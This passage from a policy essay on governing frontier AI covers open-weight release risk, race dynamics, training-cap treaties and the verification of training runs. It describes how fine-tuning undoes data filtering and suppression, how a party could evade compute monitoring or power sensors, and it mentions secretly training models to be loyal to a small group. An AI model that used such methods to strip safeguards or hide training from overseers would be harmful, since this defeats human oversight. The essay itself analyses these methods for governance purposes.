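Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and make the model actively worse at the unwanted subject, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed text in the wrong direction, adjusting the weights to make the model's predictions of that text worse. They then fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on everything. For their largest models, with about a billion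 weights, this took the following amounts of text:

| Protection | Tokens of medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then suppressing the subject after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression during training multiplied an attacker's work by about 20 at this size, compared with about three for the smallest models, which is encouraging for larger ones. Performance in biology, the closest subject the model was meant to retain, fell only slightly more than under filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, roughly the length of 15 to 20 novels. A determined attacker could collect that much text in an afternoon if the subject were ordinary medicine.

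These figures measure something different from those in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models held up against 305 million tokens, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Glarou and Jaggi stop when the model can predict the wording of medical papers, and a model can probably pick up their style and vocabulary well before it learns the facts. O'Brien and colleagues test whether the model can answer questions. That is closer to the danger a regulator is concerned with, though neither measure shows whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

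An authority could require this kind of protection without licensing or supervising training runs. It could have experts fine-tune a finished model on hostile material and permit release only if the model still couldn't help with, say, a biological attack. A developer whose model failed might have to retrain it from scratch, which is a strong incentive to filter the data at the start. Casper and colleagues found that the developer of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, had reported such tests before release.

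An authority that approves the release of model weights would have to test those models more strictly than hosted ones. Attackers can work on a published model for years, using methods that nobody knew at the time of the test, and withdrawing approval wouldn't remove the copies people already have. The authority also can't test a model before release if a foreign company publishes it without seeking approval.

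### What one more release adds

The *marginal risk* of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The expected harm without it includes any harm people could already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks.

Suppose a foreign company has already published the weights of Crane, a model that is better at hacking than Heron. Crane's release raised the number of serious attacks by criminals from 100 a year to 400 (all figures are invented). If Heron's makers publish its weights too, the number rises to 420, because a few criminals find Heron cheaper to run or better suited to a particular target. Without Crane, Heron's release would have raised the number from 100 to 350. A government that bans the release to prevent those 250 extra attacks a year will prevent only 20, which is the marginal risk of releasing Heron when Crane is already available.

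Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b. The model scores 140.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. Eleven days earlier, the Chinese company Alibaba had published a version of Qwen3 that scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, and general ability is only a rough guide to how useful a model is for a particular crime. Still, gpt-oss probably gave criminals little that they couldn't already download.

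Publishing the weights of one of the strongest closed American models in June 2026 would have added a lot to the hacking ability available in open-weight models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out that month, but was still significantly less capable than those closed models.

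Marginal risk is the right measure for judging one release, but it can mislead over a series of releases. If each of ten releases increases the number of attacks by 10%, every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, yet attacks will have grown to about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) their original number. An authority therefore also needs to track the total number of attacks. It could limit the capabilities of published models regardless of what is already available, but the limit would achieve little once a foreign developer published a model that exceeded it.

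### How long closed models stay ahead

The baseline for marginal risk rises whenever someone publishes a better model, so it matters how soon open models catch up. Epoch AI measures the delay on its general index. AISI compares models' success at hacking tasks and in simulated attacks on company networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects its research on the subject, includes a newer estimate for hacking.

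| Published | Measured by | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These numbers show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, but warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of AISI's range. The real gap may also be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show. The newsletter Interconnects adds that standard comparisons run models in simple software,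 not in the coding tools they were trained to use.

Even if open models lag closed ones by twice Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the lag is only eight months. Restricting access to a closed model like Mythos may therefore keep its abilities from criminals only for months, unless something also slows open models. Not much later, criminals can run comparable models without a cloud provider. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier or less.

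The value of a few months' lag depends on how defenders use it. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to fix the weaknesses that a new closed model can find. If an equally capable open model arrives after four to seven months, the hospitals are exposed for five to eight months. If the developer gives their security teams the closed model two months before its general release, the exposure falls to three to six months. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare while they have access to better systems than most attackers.

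### Limiting spread or preparing for it

People who want to limit the spread of dangerous models argue that strict limits on a handful of companies now would intrude less than surveillance of everybody later, because the computation needed to train a given ability is falling. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a dangerous ability that only a few companies can afford to train today would take a sixty-fourth of the computation in four years. Many ordinary firms could then train such a model, and an authority that wanted to prevent it would have to inspect all of them. If the computation required kept falling, the authority would eventually have to monitor universities and private computers too.

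Training does get cheaper, but this also weakens the case that early limits would avoid more intrusive control later. Limits on today's companies don't stop algorithms from improving, so an authority that wants to keep dangerous abilities scarce will have to extend its control as the cost of training falls, however early it started. Early limits reduce later intrusion only if they also slow the research that makes training cheaper, or if they are temporary and society uses the time to prepare. Some people would accept permanent limits, with the American and Chinese governments jointly keeping the most dangerous abilities from everyone else. That would prevent some kinds of misuse, but it would also concentrate power to an extreme degree.

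Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, prefers preparation to limits on release. She thinks governments and companies should strengthen their defences during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. Narayanan and Kapoor also put resilience first.

Supporters of open weights add that publication spreads power. Independent researchers can study the models, and no provider can change or withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. The June order cut off every customer's access to Fable 5, but users of a downloaded model would have kept theirs. Because publication can't be reversed, it protects users from arbitrary decisions, though it also protects criminals. It doesn't spread power equally, because a company with 100,000 chips can do far more with the same weights than a person with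 one chip.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with whether defenders can keep up. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

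An October 2026 experiment by Epoch AI supports Papadatos on speed. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. But these attacks relied on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which software makers can shorten. Biological attacks have fewer such remedies. Screening DNA orders and monitoring wastewater would help, but an attacker who released two diseases at once could overwhelm a health system that had prepared for one.

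The two sides also disagree about whether limits can reach the developers who matter. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American rule on publication wouldn't bind them. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open ones. If Chinese companies keep publishing, American limits on release can delay the spread of a new ability by no more than roughly the measured lag. An agreement with China, or effective control over chips, would make limits much more valuable.

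The answers may differ by kind of misuse. For hacking, most of the effort should probably go into defences, with restricted access used to gain time, because filtering training data is unlikely to help much, open models are only months behind closed ones, and defenders can repair much of what attackers exploit. The case for controlling release is stronger for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people, and human vulnerability to a pathogen can't be patched like software. Filtering has also worked best so far against this danger. If it works on frontier models too, developers could publish models that lack the most dangerous knowledge, and the public would keep most of the benefits of open weights.

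## Whether stopping a race requires one developer or only limits on all

A limit that binds only American companies gives Chinese ones time to catch up, which makes American leaders reluctant to accept any limits. Two companies in the same city can also fear that a limit on one would let the other catch up. Governments could remove this fear by letting only one project build frontier models, or by applying the same limit to every developer. A common limit centralizes AI development much less, so anyone arguing for a monopoly has to show that a common limit would fail.

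### When holding back pays

Developers are in a race when each would prefer that everyone went slower, but each will rush if it expects the others to. Whether they can stop racing depends on what each would do if it expected the others to hold back. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries that could build superintelligence. If your country rushes alone, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival rushes alone, the risk of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the world order is somewhere between the other two.

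Carlsmith doesn't say how much each world order is worth. Suppose that your country values a future it leads at 1, a future the rival leads at 0.5, the compromise at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your country can then expect the following:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
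| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35 |

You do better by rushing only if the rival rushes. If it holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If the rival values the outcomes similarly, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it. Mutual rushing is also stable, although it leaves both countries worse off. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by rushing whatever the other did, so each would break an agreement unless somebody enforced it.

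Small changes in these numbers can end mutual restraint. If your country thinks a future led by the rival is as bad as extinction, the compromise is worth only 0.5 and mutual restraint only 0.45, so rushing alone is better and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This happens when the value of a rival-led future drops below about 0.11. Leaders who doubt the danger are a bigger problem. With the original values, a leader who puts the risk of rushing alone below 32.5% will rush even if the rival holds back. Carlsmith notes that leaders who don't believe in the danger may not want an agreement at all.

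Your country's decision also depends on how much it trusts the rival, but it doesn't need to be certain. With the numbers in the table, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. The chance that every rival holds back falls as the number of rivals grows. With eight rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is only 43%. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling, as Carlsmith warns, because a country that announces its rival will obviously cheat gives the rival a reason to rush.

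### The case for a single project

A development monopoly removes the rival, so no one needs to be reassured about it. If the United States and its allies merged their frontier projects into one, the merged project's managers wouldn't have to cut tests short because a competitor was about to launch. The government would have only one set of model weights to protect. Safety researchers could also share results that companies now keep from each other.

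Davidson and Hadshar, writing for the research group Forethought, expect a single Western project of this kind to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might compete with each other, and regulation could slow the companies even if they stayed separate. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies scrutinise each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". thezvi replies that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence so that it can lead by example. This pushes others to go faster, thezvi argues, and a company could set the same example from second place.

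Merging the Western AI projects would still leave China as a rival. Pooling all the Western chips might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could then use to slow down. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to interrupt the supply of chips. The merged Western project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing at the critical moment would be politically harder. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that the merger would intensify the race between the two countries.

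A single project would also have mixed effects on security. It would have more money for protection and fewer systems to defend, but it would be a far more attractive target. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

The project would concentrate power. It would have no competitors with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct. It wouldn't need to sell its best models to compete, so the rest of society might have only weaker ones. It would probably also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. Somebody inside could more easily train the models to be secretly loyal to a small group, because fewer outsiders could detect it. The government could write checks on its power into the project's rules, or let many companies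 sell access to its models. But a monopoly can drop such policies when they become inconvenient, whereas a company in a competitive market has to serve its customers to survive.

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and someone who thought that risk much higher might accept more concentration to reduce it. Even then, a national monopoly would be a poor way to address an international race. A government can also get most of the advantages of a monopoly without creating one, by making several companies protect their weights and share safety findings.

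A joint project of all the leading countries would also remove the foreign rival. But the country in the lead would have to hand over its most valuable secrets, and the 1946 American plan for atomic energy failed partly because it required too much trust of that kind. If the joint project succeeded, no independent developer would be left to check it.

### A treaty that caps training

Under a cap, developers keep their staff, secrets and customers, but none may train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. A national regulator can enforce a cap on the companies in one country, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about that, but a cap that covers several countries requires a treaty.

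A detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition that applied these rules:

| Size of training run | Rule |
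|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and could ultimately disrupt their projects. The limits would stay in place until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades.

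The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in the American laws. It would forbid training models like DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that they generally set lower thresholds than legislation does. This makes sense because the laws use thresholds mainly to decide which developers must report, while Scher and colleagues want to prevent dangerous models from being built.

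Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adopts the same design, which would let people keep using existing models. He argues that the authority should act at training because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a small cluster can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, an authority would have to monitor even small clusters. It also could not rely on deletion, because nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

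A training cap can therefore leave everyday use almost unrestricted, provided it takes effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another model that could, or do either after modification. He considers existing models safe by this standard. That was already debatable by the autumn of 2026, since Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development in August. If this is substantial help, a treaty that didn't restrict companies' internal use of AI would let them continue the race with the models they already have.

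Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make leaders agree, but in the model above it might not be. Suppose rushing carries a 10% risk of extinction and mutual restraint carries none. Rushing alone is then worth 0.9, compared with 0.75 for mutual restraint. Restraint is better only for a country that values a rival-led future at more than 0.8. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives might value it that highly, but a government that sees its rival as a mortal enemy won't.

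The level of the cap also determines who gains from it. If the cap is near the leader's current scale, countries that are behind can catch up while the leader waits. If it is far below everyone's current scale, as in this treaty, the leader keeps the advantage of its existing models for longer. A strict cap should therefore be easier for the United States to accept than a loose one, and harder for China.

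Raising the cap later would be difficult. Carlsmith wants any agreement to allow further development once it is safe enough. But to show that its next model was safe, a country would have to explain its methods to an international body, and would assume its rival would learn them too. A complete stop avoids this problem but offers no way to resume. Of all the difficulties with caps, this one is the strongest reason to prefer a joint project, because its members would already share their methods.

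A cap also gives governments new powers at home, and Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This reply is a little awkward because they doubt that anyone could control it, but it should matter to readers who think someone could.

### How long a compute cap lasts

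A cap limits computation, while the danger comes from capability, and algorithms keep improving. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. A developer with 1/*k* of the leader's computation then matches a leader that stands still after

ln *k* / ln *g* years.

With a tenth of the computation and a threefold yearly gain, this is ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.10 years, or about 25 months. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

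| Yearly gain in efficiency | Catching up with a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate and that the smaller developer benefits. Carlsmith expects the rate to fall during a pause, because fewer people would work on algorithms and they would have less computation for experiments. AI systems that do research could raise it again. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

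The same formula shows how long the cap would work. Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP today (an invented figure). A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent such a model until algorithms became a thousand times more efficient, which would take 6.3 years at the threefold rate, 3.9 years at the sixfold rate and 1.7 years at the sixtyfold rate. Lowering the cap before then would keep it effective for longer.

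Small clusters are another weakness of a cap. In practice an H100 can do very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A dozen such clusters working together over the internet could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two months if the connections didn't slow them down. Barnett considers such distributed training one of the main threats to a cap. He suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, though lower limits would mean monitoring more people.

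### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would make the cap last longer by banning research on more capable general-purpose models and research that would make cheating harder to detect. Research on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

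Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Carlsmith is more hopeful about compute controls alone. He expects a large coalition could use them to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years if it tightened the rules as algorithms improved. He considers those first years the most valuable for safety research.

Restricting research takes more intrusive powers than restricting computation, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would enforce the restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. These methods might deter most researchers in a country whose government sincerely enforced the ban. To be confident that a rival government had no secret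 programme, or that nobody had one anywhere, inspectors would need to know a great deal about what specialists did and whom they talked to. Carlsmith finds such surveillance much scarier than the surveillance needed to control chips. Watching human researchers would also achieve little once AI systems did most of the research.

Scher and colleagues answer that without such a ban, monitoring data centres would eventually not be enough, because home computers would become dangerous too. Watching a few thousand specialists is less intrusive than watching everybody. But the ban only matters for a cap meant to last many years. A compute cap alone would probably be enough for a pause of two or three years if progress stayed near the threefold rate, partly because researchers need computation to test their ideas, but it would not be enough at the sixtyfold rate.

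### Calls for pacing in 2026

In September, the best-known appeal of 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. This was a weaker demand than a cap on all training. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two before models became critically dangerous. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, permanently and including to its training processes. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

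Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The second is legally harder, as Amodei acknowledged. Competition law is an obvious obstacle when rivals agree to hold back their products. Elon Musk supported the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That might reduce misuse but would do little to stop a race, because companies could keep competing to build stronger models for their own use, and fewer outsiders would be able to see them.

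Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Leading companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also be protecting their lead, and a limit set by a public authority would address that problem better than such an agreement. Amodei moved closer to that view in November, when he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

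The official reactions were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given it some grounds for this, since he also wanted tighter restrictions on chips for China and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake. From China's perspective, he was offering much less than mutual restraint.

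### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The two governments nevertheless agreed to start a dialogue on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the aim of keeping powerful models from "non-state actors". In September they agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent also mentioned uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject, while China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

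The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

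On November 19, Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could restrain AI. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump conceded AI has some "bad elements" that need careful handling. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent afterwards announced one point of agreement, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous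 Chinese models.

The measures under discussion would act at quite different stages:

| Measure | Status | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Training and internal use, without power to stop either |
| Limits on the rate of progress | Proposed by Amodei | Mainly training |
| Withholding new capabilities | Suggested by Musk | Release |
| American restrictions on chips for China | Tightened in November | Computing power |
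| Incident channel | Agreed, details open | Any stage, after something has gone wrong |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent | Before release, without obligations |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Announced by Bessent | Use |

The exchange of testing practices comes from a speech by Bessent, as reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Of these measures, only Amodei's limits on progress come close to a common cap on training, and neither government has adopted them. The incident channel might still make a cap easier to negotiate, because each side would learn more about what could go wrong and whether the other reports honestly.

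The chip restrictions work more like a limit on one side. In November the Commerce Department extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The restrictions may slow China down, which could make American companies feel safer about slowing down too. But they don't require any American company to do so, and they give China a reason to build its own chips as fast as it can. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

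## Verifying other actors' training runs

Neither the United States nor China would keep to a cap on training if it believed the other was secretly exceeding it. A joint project would address that fear by having researchers from both countries work on the same models. With verification, each country keeps its own projects and lets the other check that no training run exceeds the cap. If the checks work, nobody needs to own all the projects, so a development monopoly is much less appealing as a way to stop racing.

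Imperfect checks can be enough. In the earlier example of two countries, yours does better by holding back if the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Suppose your government initially puts that chance at 30%, and then inspectors who catch half of all cheats find nothing. Of 100 such rivals, 30 would be honest and 70 would cheat, and the inspectors would expose 35 of the cheats. That leaves 30 honest rivals among 65, or 46%, which is just enough to justify holding back. Inspectors who catch 80% of cheats would raise the figure to 68%. The checks help only if the result arrives before the rival finishes its model and somebody is willing to act on it.

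### How large a secret run would be

Take a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American laws. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations is more realistic. Ninety days contain about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, so the run needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If a developer could run every chip at its full rated speed, it would need about 13,000. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate, 32,000 would draw about 32 MW, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes.

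| Size of run | Chips for 90 days | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | Rooftop chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | Three or four shipping containers |

Cooling equipment usually reveals a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images and found every site above 10 MW in its sample, but none of the smaller ones. They also cite an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, so inspectors could visit every one.

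A cheat can get below that size by training more slowly. The same run spread over a year needs about 7,900 chips and 8 MW. Better algorithms also reduce the size needed. If they cut the computation needed to a third each year, then in about a year a 90-day run on 10,000 chips could match today's 10²⁶ model. Enforcing a treaty meant to keep that capability out of reach would soon require looking for sites that satellites tend to miss.

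### Finding the chips

Much of the later work on verification builds on a scheme proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under this scheme, governments would track every specialised AI chip from the factory onwards, the chips would keep occasional records of their computations, and inspectors would check a sample.

The tracking requires a *register* of who owns each chip and where it is. A register is easy to start for new chips, because few factories make them, but much harder for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect governments could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced. If those were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for about 30 secret runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, although it's unlikely that any one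 owner has them all.

*Inspections* test whether the register is accurate. Inspectors visit a declared data centre, compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, and install cameras to detect anyone adding or removing chips. This catches an owner who has secretly sold or moved chips. It doesn't show what the chips have been computing, and inspectors can't visit a building they don't know about.

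Satellite images and electricity records can help find such buildings, but they can't show whether a building is used for AI. A steady load of 10 MW could equally come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres afterwards. That seems right for future chips, but the missing million have already left the factory, so they can't be tracked from there.

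### Checking what known chips are doing

In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software copies part of the model's weights at random moments and computes a *hash*, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The owner keeps the full copy, along with *training records* that list the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. An inspector later reads the hashes from a chip and asks for the records that explain them. A computer that both sides trust then repeats a few stretches of the training to check whether they produce those weights. A company that trained Heron but claims to have trained a small weather model would have to invent records of a training run that produces Heron's weights from weather data, which Shavit thinks would be very difficult.

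Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a training run. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will hold at least one copy from any given month. A chip picked at random then has a 3% chance of exposing the run, so inspectors would have to examine about 75 chips for a 90% chance of catching it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy only 320 chips, so inspectors would have to examine about 7,600 for the same chance.

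Copies from the early part of a run don't prove a violation, because the developer might still have stopped below the limit. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, and to catch smaller violations, an authority would have to set its trigger lower. He estimates that finding runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. His estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, half of today's number, so it may be too low.

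The method misses chips that don't keep records, including many older ones. It also needs a data centre that neither side could use to steal the other's secrets. That data centre can't be tiny, since repeating just 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would occupy 320 chips for three months.

*Power sensors* reveal much less about a company's secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could review the code once, record how much power the chips draw during permitted work, and then monitor only the power. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a version of this by clamping a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200. Software given data only from permitted work, such as answering requests, then checked for anything different. It detected all 188 scored episodes in which training was hidden among permitted work, typically within three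 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That result is impressive for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for patterns across many chips, which may be feasible because a large run keeps thousands of them busy in the same way. A more serious weakness is that an owner who secretly trains a model while inspectors record "permitted" work can cause the software to treat training as permitted. The monitor may then raise no alarm, leaving inspectors with no obvious sign of a problem. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on known training work, but found that this doesn't expose every case.

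*Network limits* can make it very slow to train a large model across a data centre while still allowing the chips to run models. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange the adjustments to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes. Suppose inspectors divide a data centre into pods of 128 chips and limit each pod's outside connection to one megabyte a second (an invented figure). A pod could still send out about 250,000 tokens of text a second, but a full exchange with another pod would take 23 days. A pod training a model by itself would need more than seven months to reach even 10²⁴ FLOP.

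The limits don't require inspectors to see any code. But they would also block permitted work with images or video, and researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. The limits are probably weaker against reinforcement learning, much of which consists of generating text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking instead of restricting it, but the design is still schematic.

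*Devices built into chips* could do several of these jobs at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could securely report how much computation a run used, which other chips they were connected to, and where they were. To check a chip's location, a server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that is supposed to stay inside it. An owner who extracted the key could make another machine reply for it. O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against this kind of tampering an open problem, especially when the owner is a government.

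Until new chips are common, a small secure processor could sit beside an existing chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. If no method gives enough assurance, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off the chips while inspectors check that they stay off.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal violations that no sensor would detect, such as a data centre missing from the register. Suppose 500 people know about a secret run and each is 1% likely to report it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 99%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. A government can also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so these chances aren't independent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews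 as simple and well precedented but of unclear effectiveness. Spying doesn't need the rival's consent, but a government that learns of a violation this way may be unable to convince third countries without exposing its source.

Some of these methods could start almost immediately, while others are still mostly theoretical. The times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

| Method | Readiness |
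|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Less than a year |
| Satellite images | Less than a year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation needed |
| Network limits | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Power sensors | Promising laboratory tests |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Research, plus a data centre both sides trust |
| Location checks by timed reply | 2–4 years |
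| Secure processor beside the chip | Up to 2 years to design and test, then about a year to fit |
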